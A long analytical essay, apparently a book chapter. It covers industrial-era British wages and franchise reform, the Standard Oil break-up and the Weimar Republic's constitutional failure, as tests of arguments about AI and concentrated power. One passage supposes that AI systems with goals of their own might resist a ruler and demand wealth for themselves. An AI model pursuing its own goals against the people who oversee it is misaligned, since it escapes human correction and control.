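Allen argues that the new machines greatly increased the demand for capital, so its owners could earn high profits. They invested part of these profits, but it took decades to build enough factories and machines to make full use of the inventions. Once investment had caught up, wages rose with output. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker grew by 90 per cent and the real wage by 123 per cent.

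Other historians blame the pause on bad harvests, the wars against Napoleon and the Corn Laws, which taxed imported grain and kept bread expensive. Gregory Clark denies that there was a pause. By his figures, wages grew faster than Allen thinks and output grew more slowly, so workers gained more than their employers. Allen finds neither estimate convincing. Even if Clark is right about average wages, the rise did little to help weavers, whose trade was disappearing.

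### One law for employers, another for workers

Workers had few lawful ways to demand a larger share. The Combination Acts of 1799 and 1800 made it a crime, punishable by up to three months in prison, for them to act together for higher wages or shorter hours. The 1800 Act also banned agreements among employers to cut wages, but the only penalty was a fine, which magistrates hardly ever imposed. Parliament repealed the Acts in 1824 but restricted strikes again a year later. Until 1875 a worker could still go to prison for breaking an employment contract, while an employer who broke one only had to pay damages.

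In 1811 knitters in Nottinghamshire began smashing the knitting frames of employers who cut their pay. They claimed to follow a mythical leader called Ned Ludd, and textile workers in Yorkshire and Lancashire soon attacked other machines in his name. Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death in 1812, and the government sent about 12,000 troops to the affected districts. Britain had independent courts and published laws, so it met several of the usual requirements of the rule of law. But it fell far short of generality, the requirement that laws apply equally to everyone, because Parliament wrote harsher rules for workers than for their employers.

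Parliament could do this because workers elected almost none of its members. Aidt and Franck (2015), in *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution*, describe the system in 1830. At most 3 per cent of the English population could vote, under rules that had hardly changed in two centuries. Many constituencies were medieval towns that had lost most of their inhabitants, and a landowner or the government could often choose their members without a contest. Apart from Liverpool, the large industrial cities outside London had no members of their own. Voters declared their choice in public, which made them easy to bribe or threaten.

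### The Reform Acts of 1832, 1867 and 1884

The Whigs, who favoured limited reform, formed a government under Earl Grey in November 1830. Their bill passed an early vote in the House of Commons by 302 to 301. Grey then asked the king for a new election, which became in effect a referendum on the bill, and won a solid majority. The House of Lords still rejected the bill. In May 1832 Grey resigned, and protests and riots broke out across the Midlands and the North. The king then promised to appoint enough new lords to pass the bill, and its opponents in the Lords gave way. A different decision at any of these points could have stopped the reform.

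The Reform Act of 1832 gave the vote to town householders whose property was worth at least £10 a year, and to larger tenants in the countryside. It also moved seats from decayed boroughs to the industrial cities, but most workers still could not vote.

In 1866 a Liberal government proposed extending the vote further, and a group of Liberal MPs joined the Conservatives to defeat the bill. The Conservatives took office under Lord Derby, and the following year their leader in the Commons, Benjamin Disraeli, passed a more radical bill than the one they had opposed. It made working-class voters the majority in urban constituencies. The Act of 1884 applied similar rules to the countryside, where farm labourers and miners gained most.

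| Act | Main groups who gained the vote | Voters before | Voters after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1832 | Middle-class householders, larger tenant farmers | 344,000–450,000 | 620,000–800,000 |
| 1867 | Urban workers with settled homes | 1.4 million | 2.5 million |
| 1884 | Farm labourers, miners and other rural workers | about 3 million | about 5.7 million |

The figures for 1832 cover only England, while the later ones cover the whole United Kingdom. The range for 1832 is wide because the lowest estimate counts only people who voted. Voting became secret in 1872. Even after 1884, about four men in ten had no vote, and no woman could vote in a parliamentary election until 1918.

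### Why promises were not enough

Each of these reforms required people who already had power to share it. In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argue that the elite agreed, even though poorer voters were likely to tax them, because they feared a revolution and could not prevent one by promising to be generous.

The model has two groups, a rich elite that holds power and a poor majority without it. In most years the poor are too disorganised to revolt. Occasionally, perhaps during a slump or after a war, they are able to, and the elite would lose everything in a revolt. The elite can respond by taxing itself and paying the poor, or it can give them the vote, which lets them set taxes themselves. The poor then decide whether to revolt. They know that an elite still in power will stop paying once the danger has passed, so they cannot rely on its promise of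 future payments. They can rely more on the vote because it is hard to take back.

As an invented example, suppose workers receive 1 a year if the elite concedes nothing. In one year out of five they can threaten a revolt, and in those years the elite pays them 4. A revolt would leave them with 2.5 a year from then on, because the fighting would destroy part of what they seized. Under democracy they would receive 3 a year.

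Workers who accept promises will get 4 in one year out of five and 1 in each of the others. On average they receive

(1/5 × 4) + (4/5 × 1) = 1.6 a year.

This is less than the 2.5 they could get from a revolt, so they revolt while they have the chance. If the elite offers the vote instead, they expect 3 and stay peaceful. The elite would have preferred to keep making promises, which would have cost it an average of 0.6 a year instead of 2, but the workers would not have believed them. The first payment of 4 arrives at once, but that does not help much. Workers who value each year at 90 per cent of the one before would treat the promised payments as worth 1.84 a year, still less than the 2.5 from a revolt.

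The result changes if workers can threaten a revolt more often. In this example, promises are enough if the threat returns in more than half of all years, because the average payment then passes 2.5. A strong and permanent workers' movement can therefore make an extension of the vote less likely, because everyone knows the elite will have to keep paying. Acemoglu and Robinson apply this to Germany, which had the largest socialist party in Europe in the late nineteenth century. Its rulers introduced a welfare state but kept real power away from the elected parliament until 1918. Acemoglu and Robinson corrected the formal proposition that sets the exact conditions for this result in *Why did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2018), and *Democratization as a Continuous Choice* (2020) responded to the correction.

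Now suppose a revolt would leave workers with only 0.5 a year, because the government could crush it easily, for instance by using machines instead of soldiers. Workers already receive 1 without any concession, so revolting would make them worse off. The elite would then have no reason to offer the vote, or even to pay 4 in a bad year. If it also controlled wages, it could cut them almost to 0.5 before workers had a reason to revolt.

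The model treats the vote as permanent, but in France it was not. A revolution in 1848 won the vote for all Frenchmen. Two years later the legislature took it away from 2.8 million of them, and in 1851 Louis Napoleon ended the republic in a coup. No British government tried anything similar after 1832. The vote was also worth more in Britain, because Parliament had controlled taxation since the seventeenth century. The settlement of 1688 therefore made the vote a better promise than it would have been under a king who could ignore Parliament, although the settlement did nothing to make the elite extend the vote.

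### Threshing machines and the election of 1831

Acemoglu and Robinson point out that serious unrest came before each of the three Acts. The Luddites and several large riots preceded the first. A slump and a riot in London's Hyde Park preceded the second, after a quieter decade in which the House of Commons had seen no need for reform. They also quote Earl Grey as saying he wanted "to prevent the necessity of revolution". Osborne (2024) argues in *Comment on a passage in "Why did the West extend the franchise?"* that they misread Grey's statements and made other errors in presenting the evidence. Politicians' speeches are weak evidence in any case, because a reformer had good reason to exaggerate the danger when talking to opponents.

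Aidt and Franck found a better test in the Swing riots, which began in August 1830 near Sevenoaks in Kent. Farm labourers burned haystacks, demanded money and smashed threshing machines, which separated grain from straw and took away much of their winter work. They signed many of their threatening letters as the imaginary "Captain Swing". The labourers, who had no vote and did not gain one under the 1832 Act, were angry about wages and unemployment, and few of them made demands about Parliament.

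In *Rage against the Machines* (2020), Bruno Caprettini and Hans-Joachim Voth used newspaper advertisements for farms to identify which parishes had threshing machines, and found that riots were much more likely there. Farmers might have bought machines in places that were already troubled, so Caprettini and Voth also looked at how well the soil suited wheat, the crop for which the machines were most useful. Parishes with good wheat soil had more machines and more unrest, which supports the view that the technology itself helped to cause the riots.

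Nearly all the riots took place between the general elections of 1830 and 1831. Aidt and Franck mapped 2,818 of them and counted those within 10 kilometres of each of the 244 English constituencies. They compared these counts with the share of seats won by reformers (the Whigs and their Radical allies), allowing for each constituency's previous voting, economy and electoral rules. Each extra riot nearby raised the reformers' share by 0.47 percentage points. In the average constituency, the riots would have raised it from 42.9 per cent in 1830 to about 48 per cent, but the actual share in 1831 was 56.6 per cent.

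They also compared constituencies that had more than one riot nearby with similar ones that had one or none. By this method, the riots raised the reformers' share by about 14 points in the places affected. Riots more than 50 kilometres away made no clear difference, which suggests that voters reacted to what they saw for themselves. The riots were also not linked to the results of the 1830 election, which was held before most of them happened. There would have been a link if rioting had simply been more common in places that already favoured reform.

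Another method gives a much larger effect, about 2.5 points for each riot. The riots spread along the roads from Kent, so Aidt and Franck used walking time from Sevenoaks to predict how many riots each place would have. This is their least secure estimate, because walking time from Sevenoaks is closely tied to a constituency's location and predicts the riots much less well once latitude and longitude are taken into account.

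The riots probably did move votes in the election, but the election was only one stage of the reform. *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?* (2019) examines the earlier Commons vote, which the bill won by a majority of one. Riots in towns had some influence on members of Parliament, but riots in the countryside had none. Peaceful campaigning also mattered, and so did self-interest, since members were more likely to support the bill if their county stood to gain seats.

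The 1832 Act also fits the model poorly. Acemoglu and Robinson acknowledge that giving the vote to only some of the poor has no value as a commitment unless the poor become the majority of voters, and in 1832 they did not. The Act was more likely meant to win over the middle classes before they allied with the workers. After the riots, the authorities hanged 19 of the labourers and transported nearly 500 to Australia. Farm labourers did not get the vote until 1884.

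The model fits the later Acts better, because they gave the vote to large numbers of workers and redistribution followed. Taxes rose from about 8 per cent of national product in 1867 to nearly 19 per cent in 1927. The share of ten-year-olds in school rose from 40 per cent in 1870 to 100 per cent in 1900. Parliament legalised trade unions in 1871 and stopped imprisoning workers for breach of contract in 1875. Other countries provide similar evidence. Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* notes that democratic reforms in Denmark, Luxembourg, Belgium and the Netherlands followed the revolutions of 1848 in France and parts of Germany.

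Party rivalry is another possible explanation for the 1867 Reform Act, since Disraeli may have hoped that the new voters would vote Conservative out of gratitude. Acemoglu and Robinson doubt this, because the Act increased the number of voters by 145 per cent in the towns, where the party was weak, and by only 45 per cent in the counties, where it was strong. The Conservatives then lost the next election. The party may have decided that reform was coming anyway and preferred to write the terms itself.

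### Sewers, cholera and the self-interest of the elite

*Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?* (Lizzeri and Persico, 2004) argues that much of the elite could have gained from a wider franchise even if nobody had threatened them. When few people vote, politicians can win by handing out jobs, contracts and favours to selected voters. That leaves little money for services that benefit everyone, such as clean water. As the electorate grows, favours become too expensive and public services win more votes.

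They illustrate this with a simple election. Suppose that each citizen has 1 unit of money and only half can vote. The government can spend all the money on a water supply that is worth 3 to every citizen, or it can give the money to people it chooses. A party that takes 1 from everybody can offer slightly more than 3 to just under a third of the population. If it gives the money only to voters, it wins the support of nearly two-thirds of them, and nobody builds the water supply. Once everyone can vote, the same favours reach less than a third of the voters, so the party does better by promising water. Every member of the old elite then receives a benefit worth 3, whereas just over a third of them received nothing under the narrow franchise.

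Lizzeri and Persico prove that if politics is only about dividing up money, every member of the elite will oppose a wider franchise, so their argument depends on there being valuable public works to build. In their account, industrialisation changed the elite's interests because cities grew faster than anyone could build drains for them. Life expectancy in large provincial cities was only 29 years in the 1830s. A cholera epidemic killed 32,000 people in 1831 and 1832, and the rich could not escape such diseases by living in a better part of town.

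Public spending partly supports this account. Local government's share of government spending rose from 17 per cent in 1790 to 41 per cent in 1890, and much of the increase paid for sewers, water and paved roads. Spending on poor relief fell from 2 per cent of national income in 1820 to less than 1 per cent for most of the rest of the century. This fall is hard to reconcile with an elite buying off revolution, at least in 1832, although it is less surprising given that the new voters of 1832 were mostly taxpayers, not paupers. Lizzeri and Persico accept that fear of revolt may also have played a part.

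Timing is a problem for both explanations. According to *The Political Economy of Suffrage Reform*, neither redistribution nor spending on public health began until decades after 1832. The Whigs' main aim was to restrain the Crown by strengthening Parliament's control of the budget and adding voters with enough property to resist pressure from the king and the great landowners. On this view, the first Reform Act continued the work of 1688, and its later consequences for workers were largely unplanned.

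These accounts have different implications for an elite that no longer fears its people. If fear drove reform, reform would stop. If the elite wanted better public services, some reform might continue, but only on problems that the rich share with everyone else and cannot solve privately. In 1832, that would have included cholera but not low wages.

### Was Marx wrong, or early?

Industrial Britain is a good test of the comparison Goldstein and Salib draw with Marx. They think Marx went wrong by leaving out how markets and governments would respond as large fortunes grew. Early owners of a scarce resource cannot keep all the gains from it, because high prices encourage others to invent substitutes, and voters can tax or regulate whatever competition does not correct.

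The record supports much of this. British wages more than doubled between 1840 and 1900. Inequality rose and then fell, according to the figures Acemoglu and Robinson use. The Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 (everyone has the same income) to 1 (one person has all of it), rose from 0.40 in 1823 to 0.63 in 1871 and fell back to 0.44 by 1901. The data are poor and some historians dispute them, but few would now defend Marx's forecast that British workers would keep getting poorer.

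It is less clear that democracy raised wages. They began to catch up around 1840, more than 25 years before most urban workers could vote. If Allen is right, investment ended the pause, because each new factory needed people to run it and employers had to compete for them. Investment raises wages this way only while machines need workers. Democracy came later and brought other things, such as schools, legal unions and, between 1906 and 1914, state pensions and insurance against sickness and unemployment.

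Goldstein and Salib also describe the early industrial nations as liberal. Britain had markets, courts and a powerful parliament, and these mattered, but it also imprisoned workers for organising and denied almost all of them the vote. Britain was considerably more democratic when it corrected the problem than when the problem arose, so its existing institutions were not enough without large changes. Those changes came partly from people who broke the law, including machine-breakers and rioters.

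The correction was slow. If the shock began around 1780, wages took about 60 years to start catching up, large numbers of workers first got the vote after nearly 90, and national insurance arrived after about 130. Most of the people harmed were not the ones who later benefited. A weaver who was 20 in 1800 would have had to live to 60 to see wages in general begin to recover.

A faster shock might leave too little time for this kind of repair. If the changes of those first 60 years happened in six, Britain would hold perhaps one or two general elections in that time. The 1832 Act alone took 19 months from the formation of Grey's government, even with riots adding pressure, and the next reform act came 35 years later. Workers today have the advantage of already being able to vote. Goldstein and Salib expect that if AI replaced most workers, demands for redistribution would come from most of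 the electorate, and a government could respond to them much sooner than Victorian governments did.

Voters would then depend on keeping a right that their ancestors had to win. Goldstein and Salib, who use Acemoglu and Robinson's theory as one argument for democracy, consider the objection that the risk of revolution might fall to zero. They reply first that new technology could also give ordinary citizens cheap, powerful weapons, which would give leaders more to fear. That might keep a government attentive, but it would also give the government a strong reason to watch everyone closely, and citizens who could threaten the state could also threaten each other. Goldstein and Salib also reply that AI systems with goals of their own might resist a ruler and demand a share of the wealth. Such systems could restrain him as British workers once restrained their employers, but his concessions would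 go to them, and people would benefit only if the AI systems wanted them to.

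## Standard Oil: law against private power

In industrial Britain, the people who gained most from the new machines also had most of the influence in Parliament. In the United States after the Civil War, most white men could already vote, and reformers feared that a few companies had grown rich enough to ignore the governments those men elected. The best known was Standard Oil, which John D. Rockefeller founded in Cleveland, Ohio, in 1870 to refine crude oil into lamp kerosene. Within ten years it controlled at least 90 per cent of American refining capacity. The Supreme Court ordered it to break up in 1911. Goldstein and Salib cite the break-up as an example of how liberal democracies can deal with huge firms, but rivals had already taken much of Standard's market before the court's order.

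### Scale, railways and pipelines

Standard's first advantage was size. A tank twice as wide and twice as tall holds eight times as much oil but needs only about four times as much metal, so a large refinery cost less to build per barrel of output. Standard and the firms it grew out of increased their output about twentyfold between 1865 and 1872, according to Vernon in *The Standard Oil Story*, and in 1870 one of its refineries had 10 per cent of the country's capacity. The government later charged that by 1872 Standard had acquired all but three or four of Cleveland's 35 to 40 refineries, in the case that reached the U.S. Supreme Court as *Standard Oil Company of New Jersey v. United States* (1911). American Heritage's *1870s Standard Oil* puts Standard's share of national refining at about a third after the Cleveland purchases.

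Refiners depended on railways to bring in crude oil and carry kerosene to the ports, and large refiners could bargain for rebates, which were secret refunds of part of the freight charge. Suppose two refiners each make a barrel of kerosene for $3, pay the published rate of $2 to send it to New York and sell it there for $5.20. Each earns 20 cents. If the railway returns 50 cents to the larger refiner, he earns 70 cents. He can then cut his price to $4.90 and still earn 40 cents. His rival has to match the price, loses 10 cents on every barrel and may never learn why.

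The South Improvement Company, a scheme of 1871, went further. The railways would have paid its members, including Standard, a share of what they charged other refiners, so Standard would have profited whenever a competitor shipped a barrel. The scheme collapsed before it took effect. But Rockefeller bought most of his Cleveland rivals at about the same time, and his critics believe the threat of the scheme pushed them to sell.

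*Reappraising Standard Oil*, from the Cato Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, defends the ordinary rebates. Railways had high fixed costs and gave discounts to many large shippers who could fill whole trains. Standard also built tank cars to replace wooden barrels and leased them to the railways, so part of each rebate reflected a real saving. This defence is plausible, but rivals could not tell how much of a rebate came from lower costs and how much from Standard's bargaining power, because the rebates were secret.

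Pipelines then made Standard hard to avoid. By the late 1870s it had a near-monopoly on the means of collecting and transporting crude oil (Williamson, Andreano and Menezes, *The American Petroleum Industry*, 1966). A well owner often had no other buyer, and a rival refiner could struggle to get any crude.

Lamp users had less reason to complain, since the average wholesale price of kerosene in New York fell from 26.6 cents a gallon in the late 1860s to 6.1 cents in the early 1890s, before rising to 9.4 cents in the early 1900s. The government later accused Standard of cutting prices only where it faced competition, to ruin local rivals. McGee (1958) thought the case had "created a legend" of predatory monopoly, and the Cato Institute relies on his work to argue that the evidence for predatory pricing was weak.

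### How money became political power

The political complaints were more serious. Glaeser and Shleifer's *The Rise of the Regulatory State* (2001) collects evidence that rich companies of the period regularly escaped the law. In 1894 the journalist Henry Demarest Lloyd accused Standard of bribing witnesses, paying and pressuring judges and legislators, and destroying evidence. Ida Tarbell's history of the company supported the outline of his account. Tarbell was not neutral. She blamed Standard for ruining her father, who made oil barrels, and her brother was treasurer of a rival firm. But some payments are well documented. In 1908 the newspaper owner William Randolph Hearst released letters in which John Archbold, one of Standard's leaders, sent large sums to Joseph Foraker, a senator from Ohio. Foraker said they were fees for legal work.

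Companies could also get their way in court without breaking the law. They influenced the party organisations that chose judges, and could afford better lawyers and years of delay. Families of workers who died in industrial accidents received an average of eight months' pay, and about 40 per cent received nothing.

Standard could also choose which state's law applied to it. In 1882 its owners transferred the shares of 40 companies to nine trustees, who ran them as one business. Ohio's supreme court declared this trust void in 1892. The trustees took formal steps to dissolve it but, according to the federal government, kept control by moving shares among companies they already ran.

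From 1889, New Jersey offered a safer arrangement by letting one company own shares in others, which most states restricted. The state earned fees from companies that registered there, and Delaware soon competed with a similar law. In 1899 Standard Oil of New Jersey amended its charter, raised its share capital from $10 million to $110 million and took over the shares of the whole group. This left Standard at least as unified as it had been before Ohio won its case.

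### From the Interstate Commerce Act to the 1911 ruling

Congress began with the railways. The Interstate Commerce Act of 1887 required them to publish their rates, banned secret rebates and created a regulator, the Interstate Commerce Commission. The Commission needed the courts to enforce its orders, and the courts usually sided with the railways. Congress did not give it the power to set rates until 1906.

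The Sherman Act of 1890, which applied to business in general, banned combinations "in restraint of trade" between states and made it a crime to monopolise that trade. It defined neither offence, so judges had to decide what each one covered. In the E. C. Knight case of 1895, the government tried to undo purchases that had given one company nearly all American sugar refining. The Supreme Court held that Congress could regulate only commerce, and that refining was manufacturing. For several years, a monopoly of factories seemed beyond the Act's reach.

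Meanwhile, judges applied the Act to unions. In 1894 a federal court used it to order the leaders of a national rail strike to stop, and their union's president, Eugene Debs, went to prison for disobeying. In *Loewe v. Lawlor* (1908) the Supreme Court held that a hatters' union had broken the Act by organising a boycott, so its members could be made to pay three times the employer's losses. Like Britain's Combination Acts, the Act covered both employers and workers on paper but restricted workers more.

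The government had more success against companies from 1904, when the Supreme Court ruled against a holding company that had combined two competing railways. Two years later the government sued Standard. Standard's lawyers argued that buying property was a basic civil right, and that its companies had never been competitors because the same people had always owned them. The government replied that if only the methods of building a monopoly were illegal, a firm could use them until it was too big to challenge, then give them up and remain "beyond the reach of the law".

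A lower court ordered the group dissolved in 1909, and the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the decision in 1911, according to the Supreme Court Historical Society's *Standard Oil v. United States* (2025). Chief Justice Edward White dismissed the argument from the Knight case as one the Court had already rejected several times. He also read the Sherman Act as banning only unreasonable restraints of trade. This "rule of reason" protected ordinary contracts but made it harder for businesses to know in advance what the law forbade.

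### What the break-up changed

Standard had six months to divide itself into 34 companies. Shareholders received a proportional stake in each, so Rockefeller remained the largest shareholder, with about a quarter of every company.

The ruling did more to divide control, because each company now had its own management. William Burton, a chemist at what became Standard Oil of Indiana, had worked on thermal cracking, a process that more than doubled the gasoline a refinery could get from a barrel of crude. Head office had thought it foolhardy to use the process on a large scale, as he planned. The newly independent Indiana company approved his plan, and the other successors later copied it.

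Customers saw no clear benefit in prices. Kerosene became slightly cheaper, but the price of gasoline rose from 9.5 cents a gallon in October 1911 to 17 cents in January 1913, while car ownership grew quickly. Rockefeller's fortune grew from about $300 million at the time of the ruling to more than $900 million by the end of 1913. The Cato Institute takes this as a sign that the remedy failed. The cause is still uncertain. Economists tested several explanations, including rising demand for gasoline and the end of uncertainty about the lawsuit, and found no support for any of them.

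Obeying the Court therefore cost Standard's owners very little, which may be partly why they did so promptly. An order to give up their shares without payment would have tested the law's strength much more.

### When lawsuits stop working

Glaeser and Shleifer built a model to explain why Americans added regulators to a system that had relied mainly on courts. In it, a firm facing a penalty either pays it or spends money to escape it through bribery, intimidation, delay or political pressure, whichever is cheaper. A bigger firm saves more by breaking the rule, so deterring it takes a bigger penalty. But the cost of corrupting a judge does not rise with the size of the firm, so beyond a certain size private lawsuits no longer deter it.

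Regulators can use smaller penalties because they can check for a missing safety device before anyone gets hurt. Suppose that better brakes would cost a railway $10,000 a year and cut its yearly risk of a serious crash from 10 to 5 per cent. If the railway pays only after a crash, damages must exceed $200,000 to make the brakes worth buying, since 5 per cent of $200,000 is $10,000. If an inspector has a 50 per cent chance of noticing that the brakes are missing, a fine of just over $20,000 is enough. Now suppose that any railway can escape a penalty by spending $300,000.

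| Size of railway | Yearly cost of brakes | Damages needed | Inspector's fine needed | What still works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | $10,000 | $200,000 | $20,000 | Lawsuits or inspection |
| 10 times larger | $100,000 | $2 million | $200,000 | Inspection only |
| 20 times larger | $200,000 | $4 million | $400,000 | Neither |

To restrain the largest railway, a government has to make corruption more expensive or make the firm smaller. Glaeser and Shleifer interpret many reforms of the period this way. Civil service reform weakened the party organisations through which businesses influenced officials, and breaking up trusts made firms smaller. Many supporters of break-ups cared about politics as much as prices. The historian Richard Hofstadter wrote that they feared the great combinations would "lord it over all other interests". Tucker notes in Engelsberg Ideas that a group of German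 liberals reached a similar view after the Second World War, having seen big businesses ally with the Nazis.

Standard's record fits the model only partly. In 1907 a federal judge fined its Indiana company $29.24 million for accepting illegal rebates, and an appeal court overturned the fine the next year. This matches the model's prediction that very large penalties will fail, but nobody showed that Standard had corrupted the appeal court. Governments also won important cases against the company, in Ohio and then in the Supreme Court. Standard survived the Ohio ruling mainly by reorganising under another state's law, a method of escape the model leaves out.

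Companies can capture regulators too. *Regulation, competition, and the social control of business* argues against Shleifer that private interests can subvert both courts and regulators, so neither is always the better choice. Glaeser and Shleifer accept that regulators are vulnerable, and cite the anti-monopoly commission that Russia created in 1992. It could not stand up to large enterprises, so it drew up lists of small firms such as bakeries, whose owners often paid bribes to get off the lists.

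The model also doesn't explain the timing, since American firms had grown too large for the courts to restrain years or even decades before most of the reforms. Glaeser and Shleifer suggest that reform had to wait until enough voters worked for large companies or had lost business to them. Politicians needed those people's votes, so even here the rules depended partly on ordinary people's ability to withhold their support.

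### Who reduced Standard's share?

Williamson and colleagues estimate that Standard's share was falling well before the ruling, which supports Goldstein and Salib's view that trade disperses early advantages.

| Standard's share of | 1880 | 1899 | 1906–1911 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refining capacity | 90–95% | 82% | 70%, falling to 64% |
| Kerosene sales | 90–95% | 85% | 75% |
| Gasoline sales | – | 85% | 66% |
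| Fuel oil sales | – | 85% | 31% |

The main reason was that drillers kept finding oil in new places, including California, Oklahoma and the Gulf Coast of Texas. Texas crude yielded little kerosene, so Standard bought only about a tenth of the Gulf Coast's output. New firms such as Gulf Oil and the Texas Company sold much of the rest as fuel for industry and railways. Newcomers could also afford to enter the business, since building a typical refinery took about as much capital as the average American industrial firm had.

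The law helped in Texas, where the state had sued Standard's main affiliate under its own antitrust law. Williamson and colleagues list this legal climate as one of three usual explanations for Standard's absence from the Gulf Coast, along with the quality of the crude and better opportunities elsewhere. Pratt (1980), in *The Petroleum Industry in Transition*, finds that the way Texas enforced its laws hastened the growth of Gulf and the Texas Company, though largely by accident. According to the Oil & Gas Journal's *Antitrust and Texas politics*, Texas officials brought at least 14 antitrust and related actions against oil companies between 1889 and 1939, and political ambition was a major motive.

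New oil probably did most to reduce Standard's share, and state law helped in one important region. The 1911 ruling came too late to explain the decline. The American federal system allowed Standard to shelter in New Jersey, but it also allowed Texas to keep the company at a distance.

However, Standard was still growing. American output of refined oil rose more than eightfold between about 1879 and 1909. If Standard's output roughly followed its share of capacity, it grew about sixfold over that period. In Glaeser and Shleifer's model, a firm's size determines whether it can afford to subvert the law, so a falling market share would not have made Standard less dangerous politically. The break-up replaced Standard with smaller firms, which is the better argument for it.

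Trade also took thirty years to reduce Standard's share to 64 per cent, and did so only because rivals could find oil that Standard did not control. Goldstein and Salib's argument is weaker for a firm whose rivals have no other source of what they need.

### Did the law create the problem?

Rockefeller's power rested partly on legal inventions. According to a Macmillan history textbook, he formed a corporation in 1870 because it suited large profits and limited his personal liability. Under limited liability, shareholders can lose only what they have invested. If a refinery fire does $5 million of damage and the company has $1 million, the fire's victims generally cannot claim the rest from the shareholders. Company law also lets a business outlive its founders and, after New Jersey changed its law, let one company control dozens of others.

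Veitch (2025), in *Algorithmic A-Legality*, argues that this is how modern law normally works, and that legal institutions have long helped to create the unaccountable power they are supposed to restrain. He considers the reply that people can change the law, as England did in the 1990s when it began to treat rape within marriage as a crime. But he thinks that restraining economic power would mean giving up property, individual legal personality and other foundations of a capitalist economy.

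The Standard Oil case suggests Veitch goes too far. Courts ended one company's control of most of an industry without abolishing private property or the corporation. They forbade a use of company law that New Jersey had allowed. Veitch's argument about wealth is stronger, because the ruling left the owners' fortunes intact.

Removing a legal privilege can also be difficult when companies are free to move. In 1913, under Governor Woodrow Wilson, New Jersey passed strict limits on holding companies. Many businesses registered in Delaware instead, and New Jersey had repealed most of the new rules by 1920. The 1911 ruling was harder to avoid because federal law applied in every state.

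## Germany, 1920 to 1933: how constitutional rules failed

Standard Oil's owners obeyed the Supreme Court even though it had no force of its own. Germany's first democracy, the Weimar Republic, also relied on people obeying its rules. Its 1919 constitution (translated in *The Weimar Constitution*, German History in Documents and Images) gave the vote to all men and women over twenty and made the government answer to an elected parliament, the Reichstag. It declared all Germans equal before the law and allowed expropriation only by due process. The republic's main shocks were a lost war and an economic depression, although radio, then a new technology, played a part. An attempt to seize power under this constitution failed within days in 1920, but another succeeded in 1933.

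### The Kapp putsch

The Treaty of Versailles required Germany to shrink its army, and in January 1920 the defence minister, Gustav Noske, ordered the Freikorps, volunteer units made up largely of former soldiers, to disband. General Walther von Lüttwitz refused to accept the order. On the night of 12 March he sent one of the units, about 5,000 men, to Berlin. Noske wanted to fight, but all but one of the generals he consulted advised against it. The ministers fled, and Wolfgang Kapp, who ran agricultural credit banks in East Prussia, proclaimed himself chancellor.

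Kapp held the government buildings but could not get the government to work for him. *Arnold Brecht on the Kapp Putsch in 1920* (Brecht, 1966) describes the morning of the putsch, when Brecht was a senior official in the Chancellery. He hid the Chancellery's metal stamps in his overcoat because he remembered how unconvincing unstamped decrees had looked after the revolution of 1918. One of Kapp's men asked him to work for the new chancellor and pointed out that Brecht had once sworn an oath to the Kaiser too. Brecht replied that the last imperial chancellor had told officials to serve the republic's first leader, but nobody with lawful authority had told them to serve Kapp.

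The Social Democrats, the largest party in the government, called a general strike, and the unions backed it the same day. *Der Generalstreik gegen den Kapp-Lüttwitz-Putsch im März 1920* (Schneider, 2021) puts the number of strikers at 12 million. Trains and post stopped, and Berlin lost its electricity, gas and water. The central bank refused to pay the rebel soldiers. Kapp offered the unions a place in his government, then threatened to shoot strike leaders, and his troops fired on strikers in several towns. Kapp gave up on 17 March.

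Brecht attributes the failure of Kapp's putsch equally to the striking workers, the loyalty of most senior officials and the putsch's poor planning. The army had stood aside, and in eastern Germany a significant number of officials went over to Kapp. The constitution helped by making clear who the lawful chancellor was, which gave officials and strikers the common standard that Hadfield and Weingast describe. Kapp also needed clerks, bankers and railway workers, as any ruler did before AI systems could do some of their work.

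The republic then punished almost nobody. The general who had opposed using troops against the rebels became head of the army. The army also took in most of the rebel unit's men. Only one of the putschists stood trial, and the court gave him the minimum sentence of five years, citing his "selfless love of country". Prussia, the largest German state, did more, dismissing 94 senior regional and local officials who had been willing to follow Kapp.

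Schneider argues that the republic's enemies learned from this defeat, and from Adolf Hitler's failed putsch in Munich in 1923, to work within the political system. In 1928 the Nazi propagandist Joseph Goebbels announced that his party would enter the Reichstag to arm itself with democracy's weapons.

### Article 48 and rule by decree

The president's most important power came from Article 48 of the constitution. It let him use the army against a German state that failed in its duties. If public order was in serious danger, he could also take "the measures necessary" and temporarily suspend seven basic rights, including free speech and property. But a minister had to sign each decree, the Reichstag could annul it, and a chancellor who lost the Reichstag's confidence had to resign.

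However, the president could also dissolve the Reichstag. In July 1930 the Reichstag rejected the budget of Chancellor Heinrich Brüning, who then put it into force by decree. When the Reichstag voted to annul the decree, President Paul von Hindenburg dissolved the Reichstag and issued a new version of the decree. There was then no parliament to annul it, and a new one might not meet for three months. Dyzenhaus (1997) explains in *Legal Theory in the Collapse of Weimar* that because the president appointed the cabinet, he could always find a minister to sign his orders.

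The election that followed raised the Nazis from 12 seats to 107. The Social Democrats then tolerated Brüning's decrees, because annulling them could bring another election and more Nazi seats. In 1932 the Reichstag passed only five laws, while Hindenburg issued about sixty emergency decrees. By then the Nazis and Communists together held more than half the seats, so they could bring down any government, and the other parties had too few seats to form a democratic majority.

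### The removal of the Prussian government

Prussia had almost two-thirds of Germany's people and its largest police force. A coalition led by the Social Democrats had governed it for most of the republic's life, and Dyzenhaus calls this coalition the most important institutional obstacle to the Nazis. Before the April 1932 election, the coalition changed the rules so that a new prime minister needed an absolute majority. It lost its own majority in that election but stayed on as a caretaker because no other group could form a government.

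The new national chancellor, Franz von Papen, wanted to remove the Prussian government. In June his cabinet lifted a ban on the SA, the Nazis' private army, but kept the ban on its Communist counterpart, and then stopped the states from imposing their own bans. Street fighting killed 99 people. Hindenburg had already signed a decree putting Papen in charge of Prussia, and Papen held it until the violence gave him an excuse to use it. On 20 July he removed the Prussian ministers for failing to keep order.

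The ministers considered armed resistance but expected to lose, and as Social Democrats they were committed to acting lawfully. Weimarer Republik's *July 1932* notes that the army stood ready to put down a revolt. The labour movement was split between Social Democrats and Communists, and a general strike was much riskier than in 1920 because employers could easily replace strikers from the more than five million people out of work.

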